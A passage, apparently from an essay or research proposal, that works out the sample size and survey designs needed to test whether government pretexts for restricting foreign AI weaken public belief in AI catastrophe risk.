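The experiment would have to be large because people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, and random differences between groups can hide a small effect. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 1,225 people in each group, or 9,800 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point loss of credibility. That total is close to the combined size of Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. Detecting a 2-point loss would take four times as many people, so a smaller study that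 found no effect would not rule out modest spillover.

A single story also can't reproduce the effect of years of news about TikTok, Huawei and Anthropic. Participants might tolerate one pretext but lose patience after several. They might also forget the story within a week, so the researchers should question them again a month later.

Pollsters could study the same thing outside the laboratory. Annenberg already reinterviews many of the same people. It could ask them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and why they think the government restricts foreign AI. If the United States later banned Chinese models, researchers could see whether people who came to suspect a hidden motive also became less worried about catastrophe.
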